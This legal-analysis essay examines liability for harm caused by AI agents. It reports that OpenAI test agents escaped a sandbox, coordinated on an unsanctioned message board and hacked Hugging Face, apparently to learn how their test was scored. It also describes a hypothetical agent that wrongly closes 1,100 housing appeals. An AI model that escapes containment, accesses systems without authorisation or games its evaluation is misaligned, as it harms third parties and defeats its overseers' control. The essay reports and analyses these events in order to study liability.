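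Direct corporate fault means the company itself did wrong. For most serious crimes, the Code requires that the board or a senior manager authorised the offence or recklessly tolerated it. Such a person is usually easier to find in a small firm, where the owner makes most of the decisions, than in a large one. After an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, Arizona prosecutors found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". They charged the safety driver, who eventually pleaded guilty to endangerment. The charge had a factual basis, since federal investigators had blamed the crash mainly on her failure to watch the road. Still, Mukherjee and Chang worry that blame will fall on whoever is closest to the machine, however little control that person had over it.

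Some countries can convict a company without proving that any one manager was guilty. Under Britain's corporate manslaughter law of 2007, a company can be guilty if the way its senior managers organised its work was a substantial part of a gross breach of its duty of care. This approach suits the housing office better than the others, because nobody in particular decided that people would stop reading appeals. But a gross breach is still hard to prove when other offices do the same.

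### When each party knows a different part

Suppose a developer sells a general-purpose AI agent, a contractor sets it up to process a city's housing appeals, and a city housing manager gives it instructions. On Monday the manager tells the agent to get the backlog below 500 by Friday. The agent closes 1,100 appeals from people who have appealed before, and none of them can appeal again.

| Party | What it knew | What it did not know |
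|---|---|---|
| Developer | In tests, the model tended to close the slowest cases when told to shorten a queue | That anyone was using it for appeals |
| Contractor (deployer) | The agent could close an appeal without approval, and closing was final | The model's tendency, and the manager's target |
| Manager (user) | Her target and her deadline | The model's tendency, and that it could close appeals alone |

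Anyone who knew all three facts would have been practically certain that people would lose their appeals, which counts as knowledge under the Code, but nobody knew more than one. Each fact is fairly harmless alone. A tendency to close slow cases does little damage in an email inbox, and managers routinely set deadlines.

No one here is liable under rules that require a guilty mind, because no one wanted or knew about the result. No one with a guilty mind was acting through the agent, there was no offence to assist, and no employee was guilty. Courts sometimes pool what the employees of one company know, but three organisations are involved here. The remaining question is whether each of them should have asked or told the others something.

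The law could require developers to tell their customers about harmful tendencies they found in testing, and deployers to tell users what the system can do without approval. If the contractor had received the developer's warning and still left the agent free to close appeals, a prosecutor could at least argue recklessness. Such a duty would have limits, because developers cannot disclose tendencies they haven't found, and a warning deep in a long manual may go unread.

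Secrecy can make the problem worse. The Houston school district scored teachers with a vendor's proprietary algorithm and based dismissals on the scores. In 2017 a federal court sided with the teachers on their due process claim, because the method was secret and they had no meaningful way to check their scores. A public body in that position may be unable to explain its own decision, because the vendor controls the information it would need.

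### Tracing fault through the system

Mukherjee and Chang's proposal, Operational Agency, uses evidence about the AI system to find fault in people. They call corporate personhood an "opaque" legal fiction because the company has its own rights and duties and often shields the people behind it. Operational Agency is meant to be "permeable", as when courts "pierce the corporate veil" and look through a company to its shareholders. A court would discuss the system's goals and foresight only to determine who was responsible for them.

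The court would examine the system's goal-directedness in place of intent, its predictive processing in place of foresight, and its safety architecture in place of the standard of care. It would then draw a causal graph, with people, organisations and AI systems as points and the influences between them as arrows. It would use the graph to divide fault among the developer, anyone who fine-tuned the model, the deployer and the user.

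One of the article's case studies is an October 2023 collision in which a driverless Cruise car dragged a pedestrian who was trapped beneath it. Its sensors had detected and tracked her, but the software misread the crash as a sideways collision and the car pulled over, its default manoeuvre. The three features are fairly easy to identify here. The car's goal was to get out of traffic, it had data about the pedestrian but failed to recognise that she was pinned, and its safety routine did not adequately allow for somebody under the car. The arrows lead to the people who designed and approved that routine, while a passenger who had only asked for a ride would have contributed almost nothing.

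Cruise suits the method because one company built and operated the car and a specific routine caused the damage. In the housing appeals, the arrows would run from three organisations, and the harmful behaviour arose from training. The system's goal-directedness is then weak evidence of what any human intended. A developer that rewards speed may unintentionally produce a system that evades reviewers, though the developer may have been negligent about testing. Safety architecture is better evidence because people usually choose it. In the housing appeals, someone at the contractor decided, or at least accepted, that the agent could close appeals without approval.

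The graph also assumes that investigators can separate what each party contributed. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) had argued a month earlier, in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, that human and machine contributions can become too entangled to separate in modern systems. For those cases they favoured enterprise-level strict or no-fault schemes, so that courts would not have to trace causes. The two proposals can coexist, but a legislature would have to specify when courts should stop trying to trace causes.

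Jason Allen and Florian Gamper reject both legal personality for AI and the view that AI systems are "mere tools", in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Allen & Gamper on Artificial Intelligence, Liability and Agency* (2026). Their framework for liability has four parts: artifactuality, affordance, agentivity and attribution. Roughly, these cover the system's nature as a manufactured thing, the uses it makes possible, how far it behaves like an agent, and the person to whom the law assigns what it does. Under this framework, liability always ends with a natural or legal person.

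Allen and Gamper then use a matrix of transparency, supervision and predictability to choose the legal response, from ordinary fault through strict liability to prohibition. If a housing system explained its decisions and waited for a clerk's approval, for example, a court could apply ordinary fault rules to the people around it. If the system were opaque, unsupervised and unpredictable, a stricter rule would make more sense. It would also remove a deployer's incentive to choose a system that nobody can understand in order to escape liability.

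### What California's AB 316 leaves to prove

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, rules out one response to these difficulties. In civil cases where a plaintiff alleges that AI caused harm, a defendant who developed, modified or used the AI may not argue that it caused the harm autonomously. In the housing case, none of the three organisations could defend itself by saying that the agent made its own decision.

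Plaintiffs must still prove that they suffered harm, that the defendant caused it, and whatever fault the claim requires. AB 316 expressly lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The developer could argue that it had no reason to foresee housing appeals, the contractor could blame the developer for not disclosing the tests, and the manager could blame both. A civil jury can divide the damages among them, but a criminal court cannot divide guilt for an offence in the same way.

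AB 316 also does not address the effect that most concerns Mukherjee and Chang. They argue that autonomy protects people from liability mainly by making foresight and intent hard to prove, and a defendant can benefit from that without ever mentioning autonomy. A legislature could easily copy AB 316 into a statute on control-eroding conduct, but the statute would still have to specify whose state of mind matters.

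### Does a user's permission cover the agent?

The AI company Perplexity makes a web browser, Comet, with an assistant that can shop for its user. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's launch that its AI products could not use the Amazon store, and Perplexity declined to have the assistant identify itself in a way that would let Amazon block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, which punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation.

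Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a district judge barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's systems. Amazon had refused the agents permission, although customers had granted it. The judge relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 case in which Facebook could shut out another company even though users had willingly shared their passwords with it.

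Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) sets out the parties' arguments on appeal about whose intent counted. Perplexity attributed any intent to enter password-protected pages to the user, who had directed the assistant. Amazon replied that Perplexity's servers were not passive, since they sent the assistant instructions on what to do there. Perplexity's reply brief, as summarised in MLex's *Perplexity says Amazon's case over AI agent a misfit* (2026), denied that building a browser and automatically answering prompts amounted to intentional access. One judge asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?", according to a hearing report carried by Stockopedia.

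On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction because, on the evidence so far, Perplexity had not accessed Amazon's computers. The assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers and gets instructions back, but only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. The user therefore accessed Amazon's computers, and the assistant was "a tool, not a person". The court did not decide whether a customer's permission overrides Amazon's refusal.

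This put the act and the knowledge with different parties. Perplexity knew that Amazon had refused, but a customer who asked the assistant to buy toilet paper may not have known. The judges read the statute narrowly partly because Amazon's theory could expose users to criminal liability. But in McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the legal scholar Eric Goldman asks what legal position users are in if Perplexity is not liable. A footnote in the opinion leaves Amazon free to regulate users through its terms of service.

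On 10 September the Ninth Circuit denied Amazon's request for a rehearing, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), so the August ruling stands. The lawsuit continues in the district court. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, in which it relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. The Ninth Circuit said it was not creating a general legal regime for AI agents, and it left tort claims open.

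The result depended heavily on the product's design, which is worrying for drafters. Ropes & Gray advises AI companies that they are less likely to face liability under the hacking law if the user's device makes the contact. If a statute punished "whoever removes a human reviewer from a public decision", a developer could similarly arrange for the customer to click the last button. A broader verb may not be enough, because California's computer law also covers a person who causes access, and the Ninth Circuit still reached the same result under it. It would be safer to name developers, deployers and users in the statute and give each a duty.

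### The case for each party

Developers are the obvious choice if the aim is to prevent harm efficiently. They can test a model before anyone uses it, and a single correction protects every city that buys it. But a developer often cannot tell whether its model is handling housing appeals or a warehouse queue, and if it were liable for harm in every setting, it might refuse public-sector customers. A developer has a much weaker excuse for ignoring or concealing something its own tests revealed.

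The deployer decides what the system may do without approval and whether anyone still reads the appeals. These decisions are closest to the harm, and they usually leave records. A deployer that cannot inspect the model and has to trust what the vendor says about it has a fair defence to a charge that it should have known about a hidden tendency. That defence is weak if the charge is that the deployer made closures final and gave nobody the power to reopen them, since that would be risky with almost any model.

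The case for judging people by their purpose is strongest for users, because the user may be the only person who knows what an instruction is for. The president cannot blame a developer for agents that did what he wanted. But most users are like the housing manager and know very little about what an agent does with their instructions. Goldman worries that people could face serious legal trouble just for failing to check whether every website they visit permits their software. If users were liable for whatever an agent did, ordinary clerks would bear risks they could neither see nor control.

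A statute could cover all three parties and set a different level of fault for each, just as the Code varies the level of fault by element. It could require purpose for users, recklessness about permissions and appeal routes for deployers, and negligence in testing and disclosure for developers. In the housing case, the manager would then not be liable. The contractor would be liable if it had recognised the danger of letting the agent close appeals permanently and had gone ahead anyway. The developer would be liable if a reasonable company would have told its customers what the tests had shown.

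## How has the law handled AI agents that attacked a company?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A person who did the same would have committed a crime, but nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to do it, and no human had intended the attack. Johnson (2026) reports in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that experts and policymakers want AI companies to face consequences for such attacks, but that existing law may offer no clear-cut answer.

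### The attack and the agents' motive

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. According to *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the test consisted of hundreds of real software flaws, each of which an agent had to turn into a working attack. OpenAI had reduced the models' usual safeguards and put the models in a sandbox, a closed environment whose only link to the outside was a channel for downloading software.

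According to *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), the models found a flaw in that channel on 9 July and reached the internet. Two days later they got into Hugging Face's systems, and on 16 July Hugging Face announced an intrusion involving about 17,000 separate actions. OpenAI confirmed some days later that the models were its own.

According to early accounts, which relied on OpenAI's, the agents were looking for the answers to the test. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, investigated and found in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how OpenAI scored the test, rather than stealing the answers.

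On either account, the break-in was a means to something else. The agents would probably have left Hugging Face alone if they had been sure of getting the information anyway, so they meet Ward and colleagues' test for intending the break-in. Prosecutors cannot charge the software, which arguably intended the break-in. They can charge the company, but it apparently did not want the break-in to happen.

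### Intentional access

Amazon used the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act against Perplexity. Of the Act's several offences, the most natural fit is intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and obtaining information from it.

Most of its elements look provable. The Act defines "person" to include companies, Hugging Face had not given permission, and the agents reportedly used compromised credentials. OpenAI may also find it harder than Perplexity did to argue that somebody else accessed the computers. Even if its agents were only tools, like Perplexity's assistant, they were OpenAI's tools, because they ran in its own research environment and had no outside user.

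The difficult element is "intentionally". Congress replaced "knowingly" with that word in 1986, and a Senate report explained that the Act should not cover "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless" access. A company's intent normally comes from the people who work for it, and OpenAI's staff had put the agents in a sandbox to keep them away from other people's computers. Cohen and colleagues report that, as of August, no court had addressed how to measure intent when an AI system causes the intrusion.

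Section 1030(a)(5) of the Act covers damage, which means impairing data or a system or making it unavailable. It has three grades:

| Offence | State of mind about the conduct | State of mind about the damage | Usual maximum for a first offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a)(5)(A) | Knowingly transmits a program, code or command | Intends it | 10 years |
| (a)(5)(B) | Intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation | Is reckless about it | 5 years |
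| (a)(5)(C) | Intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation | None required, if the access causes damage and loss | 1 year |

The longer sentences need serious harm, such as losses of at least $5,000 in a year.

This is the *Model Penal Code*'s method of giving each element its own level of fault. The last row imposes strict liability for the result, so someone who deliberately breaks into a computer is liable for the damage that follows, even if they did not intend it. But prosecutors must first prove intentional access. If OpenAI did not intentionally access Hugging Face's computers, it is not guilty under (B) or (C), however much damage its agents did. The first row does not require access, but it requires somebody to have intended the damage, which is even further from what happened.

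### The Morris worm

The best-known precedent is the case of Robert Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell who released a "worm", a program that copies itself from one computer to the next, in November 1988. He wanted to show how poor network security was without anyone noticing the worm, so he had it check whether each computer already had a copy. Morris worried that system administrators would fake a "yes" to keep the worm out, so he programmed it to copy itself anyway one in every seven times it got that answer. He badly underestimated how often it would check, and computers crashed or froze at universities, military sites and medical research facilities across the US. Morris and a friend sent out instructions for killing the worm, but the network was too clogged to deliver them in time.

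Morris argued that the government had to prove he intended the harm as well as the access. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a federal appeals court held that "intentionally" applied only to the access, and upheld his conviction. His sentence was three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. The version of the Act that applied to him had a single damage offence. The modern Act keeps the court's rule in (a)(5)(C), a lesser damage offence.

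Cohen and colleagues think *United States v. Morris* supports liability for AI companies because the worm spread without further direction from its creator. They are right that Morris did not pick his targets one by one. A defendant can violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act even if no human chose the particular computer.

Although Morris did not expect the crashes, he had designed the worm to enter computers where he had no account, and the court relied on that design. OpenAI had aimed its agents at test targets and tried to keep them away from everything else, though its efforts were evidently inadequate. So *Morris* would help a prosecutor who had already proved intentional access, but it does little to prove that the access was intentional. *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), which Cohen and colleagues also cite, has the same limit. A federal court in Georgia let a claim proceed over a remote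 software update that had accidentally damaged a car's system, but Porsche had meant to send the update.

A prosecutor might reply that OpenAI did want its agents to break into computers, though not these ones. Criminal law sometimes transfers intent from one victim to another. If a man tries to kill his wife by shooting at her but kills a neighbour instead, he is guilty of murdering the neighbour. But OpenAI was entitled to attack its own test machines, so it had no wrongful intent to transfer. It is more like a marksman at a shooting range whose bullet goes through the back wall and hits someone in the street. He may have been reckless in relying on the wall, but he did not intend to shoot anyone.

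### Were the reduced safeguards reckless?

Cohen and colleagues argue that a prosecutor could call OpenAI's conduct reckless disregard of a known risk. People at OpenAI had decided to use a highly capable model, disable its safeguards, leave it a restricted route to the internet and tell it to exploit software flaws. In OpenAI's favour, the sandbox was a precaution, and the flaw in the download channel was previously unknown. A prosecutor would also need evidence of what the people running the test thought might happen.

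The larger problem is that under the Act, recklessness is enough for the damage, but the access must be intentional. Cohen and colleagues quote this requirement but do not explain how even extreme carelessness about a sandbox would meet it. Their argument would be much stronger under a statute that punished recklessly causing unauthorised access.

Ryan Calo, a law professor who co-directs the University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab, doubts that a criminal case would succeed. The lab's *Legal gray area surrounds AI models launching cyberattacks, Co-Director says* (2026) quotes him as saying that the company or individual would have to be "at least reckless", which he explained as being "substantially certain the crime would occur" and building or prompting the system anyway. Under the *Model Penal Code*, that degree of certainty is knowledge, and a person can be reckless about a risk that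 will probably never materialise. Calo's test is therefore too demanding for damage, but it seems about right for access, where recklessness is not enough. His doubt about a criminal case is justified on the facts so far.

Evidence about the preceding weeks could change it. California alleges there were signs in those weeks that the agents had escaped and were misusing other people's computing resources. If an engineer understood those signs and let the test continue, OpenAI would look more like Justice Kagan's getaway driver, who sees the pedestrian and drives on. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it.

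Calo added that proving such an attack could have been anticipated "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen". The next laboratory will certainly find it harder to claim that it couldn't have foreseen one. That helps a claimant who has to prove negligence, and perhaps a prosecutor who has to prove recklessness about damage, but it doesn't prove that access was intentional, even if many laboratories have the same accident.

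Political pressure to prosecute does not change the elements of the offense either. In June 2026, a month before the attack, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directs the attorney general to prioritize hacking cases against people who use AI to access or damage computers illegally. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record every decision to lower a safeguard, with the risk assessment and the names of those who approved it, because a documented analysis can rebut a charge of recklessness. But if a memo identifies the risk of escape and the company does not act on it, the memo could help prove recklessness, because it is evidence that somebody knew about the risk.

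British law has a similar gap. Mishcon de Reya points out that the basic offence in the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires an intent to secure unauthorised access, which OpenAI does not appear to have had. The firm asks whether negligently or recklessly releasing a system that can cause real harm should itself be an offence. Such an offence would apply the mental element to the release, which people decide on, rather than to the break-in.

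### California's civil case

Over the summer, a coalition of 15 states wrote to OpenAI demanding answers, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California sued on 16 November. It did not have to solve the problem of intentional access because it brought a civil case under two much broader laws, cited on the first page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*.

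California's unfair competition law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state's Supreme Court has described it as imposing strict liability for losses that an unfair practice causes. A practice can count as fraudulent if it is likely to mislead the public, even if the company believed what it was saying. The "unlawful" branch, however, relies on violations of other laws, so a claim based on a hacking offence would still require proof of that offence's mental element.

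The other is public nuisance, a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right the public shares. Blocking a highway is the textbook example. A court can order whoever is responsible to abate the nuisance, meaning to stop it or clean it up.

Neither law carries prison time, and the state needs to show only that its case is more likely true than not. The state is mainly seeking court-ordered changes (Associated Press, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026), along with civil penalties.

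California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and dismisses talk of rogue AI as science fiction. That fits with AB 316, which bars defendants in many civil cases from blaming the AI's autonomy. Foreseeability, though, concerns what a company should have expected. The state makes other allegations about what OpenAI actually knew:

- It knowingly developed advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.
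- It knew that the models it was testing were dangerous, and was "well aware" that they behave unpredictably and can act destructively or deceptively.
- It had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade.
- It continued testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models.

The state also alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed protections during testing, which bears on purpose only with respect to the removal itself. It alleges too that OpenAI "ignored or missed" the signs of escape, and these verbs describe different levels of fault. A company that ignores a warning it has understood is reckless, while one that misses the warning is at most negligent. A criminal prosecutor would have to prove which it was, but California can plead both.

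Knowledge may matter even in the civil case. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court upheld public nuisance liability against companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes, but it required proof that they knew of the hazard when they promoted it. If the court in San Francisco follows that approach, California will need its allegations about what OpenAI knew. Knowing of a hazard is much easier than knowing of a particular attack, since OpenAI could know that its models were dangerous without being practically certain that they would break into Hugging Face or anywhere else.

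According to the complaint, OpenAI told the California Attorney General that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The value of this figure as evidence of knowledge depends on when OpenAI's staff learned of the incidents. An incident they recognised in June 2026 would show what they knew before the attack, but one they discovered in an August review would show only that their monitoring was poor.

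The state separately claims that OpenAI misled the public by assuring it that the company tested its models under strict control and constant oversight. This claim doesn't depend on anyone's state of mind toward Hugging Face, because if the assurances were false and likely to deceive, the wrong was complete before any agent escaped.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, answered that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) also quotes his complaint that the suit singles out OpenAI over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". That claim could help OpenAI's legal defence, because its failure looks less like a gross departure from normal care if every laboratory struggles to contain its agents. It could also weaken the defence, since a danger that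 every laboratory has identified is hard to call unforeseeable. OpenAI's reply does not address why it lowered the safeguards or who was watching, the subjects of most of the allegations. No court has yet ruled on them.

### Strict liability and recklessness in the Senate

On 30 September, between the attack and the lawsuit, a Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, held a hearing on AI agent attacks. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the senators that existing civil law could help a good deal. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair and deceptive practices, and tort law has adapted to new technology before. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that he also saw a role for criminal law, but warned that the need to prove intent, a standard written for human perpetrators, could limit it in some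 cases. He encouraged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers.

According to LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, Ohm recommended strict liability only for serious physical injury or death connected to an AI-related cyber incident, and would apply it to deployers as well as developers. That would not cover Hugging Face's losses. For those, Ohm suggested amending the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act so that people could sue developers and deployers when an AI agent commits a cyberattack. The Act already lets victims sue, but only over a violation, so they would again have to prove intentional access. It also expressly excludes claims for negligently designed software. A new right to sue would have to change both rules to make much difference.

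Hawley preferred a recklessness standard. He compared AI agents to other products and said that if a company makes one "in a reckless kind of way" and it causes significant harm, the people who made it should be responsible. According to Roll Call, he planned a bill under which developers would be held responsible for designing agents recklessly and users for deploying them recklessly. The bill would also clarify that both can face criminal penalties for hacking.

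On 1 October, he and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the bill as the AI Agent Accountability Act in a press release carried by Targeted News Service. It is unclear whether they have formally introduced it. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes the bill as introduced, but LaCasse wrote a day later that the senators had announced plans to introduce it.

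*美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Chinese-language news report, gives the most detailed description of the bill. According to the report, the bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to create two kinds of civil and criminal liability. A developer would be liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place and knew, or should have known, that its agent was capable of hacking. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would "recklessly" cause hacking damage or loss.

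If this is accurate, the developer's offence is closer to negligence than to recklessness. "Reasonable safeguards" and "should have known" are negligence terms, and a company could commit the offence without anyone there having noticed a risk. That is unusual for a crime that might carry prison, and Murphy has said that executives could face jail. The operator's offence is stranger because it seems to require a person to know something about the agent's recklessness, which would force courts to decide whether software can disregard a risk. Perhaps the original wording is "knowingly or recklessly" and the translation ran the words together. The two versions would lead to very different trials, so the exact text matters more than the senators' summary.

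If the developer's offence applied to the Hugging Face attack, prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone wanted to enter Hugging Face's computers, a requirement that protects OpenAI now. OpenAI plainly knew that its models could hack, because it was testing that ability. Prosecutors would then have to prove that its safeguards were unreasonable, which they could do by examining the sandbox, the download channel and the monitoring.

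### Where a hack differs from a loss of public control

A law on control-eroding conduct could easily repeat the hacking statute's mistake. If it punished anyone who "intentionally removes the public's means of contesting a decision", the contractor whose agent closed 1,100 housing appeals would have much the same defence as OpenAI, because nobody at the contractor meant to remove those means. But somebody did decide to let the agent close appeals without approval, just as somebody at OpenAI decided to lower the safeguards. If the statute attaches the mental element to such decisions, prosecutors can prove it from contracts, settings and emails.

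Public nuisance has a different advantage in that it protects rights that belong to everyone, so a government can sue without finding one person who has lost money. But California defines nuisance in terms of health, the enjoyment of property and free passage along roads and rivers. A judge would have to interpret that definition very broadly for it to protect a working appeals process.

Permission is a more basic difference, because hacking law depends on it. The agents had no right to be in Hugging Face's systems, whereas the housing office bought its ranking system, installed it and gave it the files. Even the president who wants to rig an election may have authorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a Georgia police sergeant who searched a licence-plate database for money had not violated the ban on exceeding authorised access. His purpose was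 improper, but he was entitled to use the database. If the president's agents log in to the electoral roll with valid government credentials, the same reasoning could protect them from that charge. Prosecutors might still use the offence of intentionally causing damage, which also covers insiders, or rely on election law.

Hugging Face also knew it had been attacked. It had logs showing what the agents did and when, a security team that could contain them, and a reason to find out who was responsible. OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face. Even hacking victims don't always notice, and two of the three organisations that Anthropic's models got into had not. But once investigators looked, they could name the organisations and work out the dates.

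The housing applicants are also identifiable, and each lost an appeal on a particular day. The city's wider loss has no specific date, since it might have come when the office bought the software, when the last clerk who could rank applications by hand retired, or when the council stopped asking for the figures. Some of these changes saved money, and nobody in the office had a reason to report any of them as an incident.

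A different Hawley bill, co-sponsored by the Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal, comes closer to covering this kind of harm. It would have the Department of Energy set up a programme to test advanced AI and evaluate the risk of "adverse AI incidents". Roll Call reports that these could include a loss of control, but also a "significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets". This definition is based on effects and has no mental element. A term as loose as "significant erosion" can work in a testing programme, where the worst result of reading it too broadly is an unnecessary evaluation. A court that had to fine someone would need to know how much erosion is significant and how much of it the defendant caused.

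## Should the definition require purpose?

Courts would not have to measure erosion so precisely if the offence depended on what people were trying to do. They already convict people of attempted murder without asking how close the victim came to dying. A statute could likewise forbid using an AI system with the aim of reducing people's collective ability to make, contest or reverse public decisions. A prosecutor could then prove the offence without showing how far that ability had fallen.

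### The case for purpose

Purpose fits ordinary ideas of blame better than any lower level of fault, and a law that punishes only purpose would never imprison the housing manager who wanted shorter queues. Most people would think worse of the president whose agents remove opposition voters from the roll, even if the manager's software shut out more people.

A purpose requirement also gives fair warning, because people can obey it without predicting the effects of their actions. A city manager can't know how many other cities will buy the same software or what the combined effect will be, but she knows what she is trying to achieve.

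A purpose requirement can also distinguish sabotage from lobbying. Suppose a trade association has an AI system write 40,000 comments on a proposed pesticide rule, and the regulator, which cannot read them all, cancels its public hearing. The association was trying to win the argument. Now suppose an official at the regulator secretly orders the same 40,000 comments to give herself an excuse to cancel. The public loses its hearing in both cases, but only the official was trying to take it away. If the law ignored that difference, cautious groups might stop writing to regulators.

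A purpose requirement alone can't distinguish every plot from ordinary politics, though. A party that campaigns to abolish planning appeals wants the result the statute describes, and it may well use a chatbot to write its leaflets. The campaign is legitimate because the party asks voters to agree. A purpose offence would therefore need a further element, such as deceiving or bypassing the people entitled to decide, to avoid criminalising constitutional reform.

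### Texas's intent-based law

The clearest AI statute built on intent is the Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (TRAIGA), which took effect on 1 January 2026. Its sponsor, Representative Giovanni Capriglione, had first proposed a test of effect. Capriglione (2025), in *H.B. No. 1709*, defined algorithmic discrimination as any condition in which a deployed system "creates" unlawful discrimination, and would also have required impact assessments and bias testing. According to Driscoll (2026), in *Texas AI Law at 6 Months*, that bill failed because of industry opposition and the Trump administration's attitude to regulation, and Capriglione filed a much shorter one in March 2025.

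The version that passed forbids developing or deploying an AI system in a way that "intentionally aims" to encourage suicide, violence or crime, or "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate" against a protected group. A disparate impact, meaning a heavier burden on one group, is not enough by itself to prove that intent. The provision closest to covering conduct that erodes human control forbids developing or deploying a system "with the sole intent" that it impair an individual's rights under the U.S. Constitution.

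The word "sole" greatly weakens that provision. If a governor orders a system that keeps the electoral roll up to date and also strikes off opposition voters, the governor's lawyer can say that disenfranchising people was not the only aim, because keeping the roll accurate is a real and useful one. Anyone competent who planned such an abuse would include a legitimate function to avoid the provision. The provision also protects only individual rights. If a legislature can no longer pay benefits without its software, the public has lost control of something important, but probably no individual has lost a constitutional right.

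Other sections narrow the Act further. Only the attorney general can sue, and a defendant is not liable for someone else's prohibited use of its system. The attorney general must first give written notice and wait 60 days, and cannot sue if the violator fixes the problem in that time, documents the fix and changes its policies. That makes sense for a careless company but is odd here, because most of these provisions cover only those who broke the law on purpose. Penalties run from $10,000 to $200,000 per violation, with a daily charge for continuing violations.

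One section uses a different design that drafters might prefer. It bars a government body from using AI with the intent to give people a social score if the score "results or may result in" certain harms, such as treatment out of proportion to what the person did. The state must prove that the body meant to score people, but not that it wanted the harm.

Driscoll reports that by June 2026 Texas had not sued anyone under TRAIGA or imposed any penalties. The state had an obvious chance to use the law on 23 October, when Attorney General Ken Paxton sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The petition alleges, among other things, that ChatGPT "promotes self-harm to users while falsely representing its safety". TRAIGA has a section about AI that encourages self-harm, but Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT Safety and Minors' Access* (2026) lists only two counts,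 under the state's deceptive trade practices law and a law protecting children online.

Driscoll had noted in June that the deceptive practices law requires less proof than TRAIGA's intent standard. Paxton's account of OpenAI's motives suggests why that mattered. Klibanoff (2026), in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*, quotes his office as blaming a quest to win the AI race and get rich, "despite knowing the dangers of ChatGPT". That describes a company that accepted harm in pursuit of other goals, but TRAIGA's section on self-harm requires an intentional aim. Under the consumer law, Texas is seeking up to $10,000 per violation and a court-appointed expert to approve new models, according to Smalley (2026) in *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety*. OpenAI responded that it works continually with experts to reduce risks, and no court has ruled on the claims.

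This record doesn't prove that TRAIGA has failed. The Act is less than a year old, and a ban on rare, deliberate wrongs should produce few cases. Enforcement may also change under a new attorney general. Law360's *Democrat Nathan Johnson Wins Race For Texas AG* reports that Johnson beat the Republican candidate in November. But when the state's lawyers wanted to hold an AI company responsible for widespread harm, they chose a law that didn't require them to prove that the company aimed to cause it.

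### "Because of" and "in spite of"

American constitutional law has used a purpose test for half a century. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), two Black applicants rejected by the District of Columbia police challenged "Test 21", a verbal skills exam that the government gave to prospective employees. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a neutral rule does not violate equal protection merely because it burdens one race more than another. Challengers must trace that effect to a discriminatory purpose.

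Three years later the Court had to decide what purpose meant when everyone could foresee a law's effect. Helen Feeney had worked for the state of Massachusetts for 12 years and passed several exams for better jobs. Each time, the state ranked her below male veterans with lower scores, because its law gave every qualifying veteran lifetime preference over every non-veteran. Fewer than 2% of the state's veterans were women, according to the encyclopedia entry *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney*. A lower court thought the consequences for women were too inevitable to have been unintended.

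In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), seven of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices accepted that legislators could foresee that their law would harm women, but held that this did not establish a discriminatory purpose. Such a purpose requires choosing a course at least in part "because of" its adverse effects on a group, not merely "in spite of" them. This is roughly the *Model Penal Code*'s line between purpose and knowledge.

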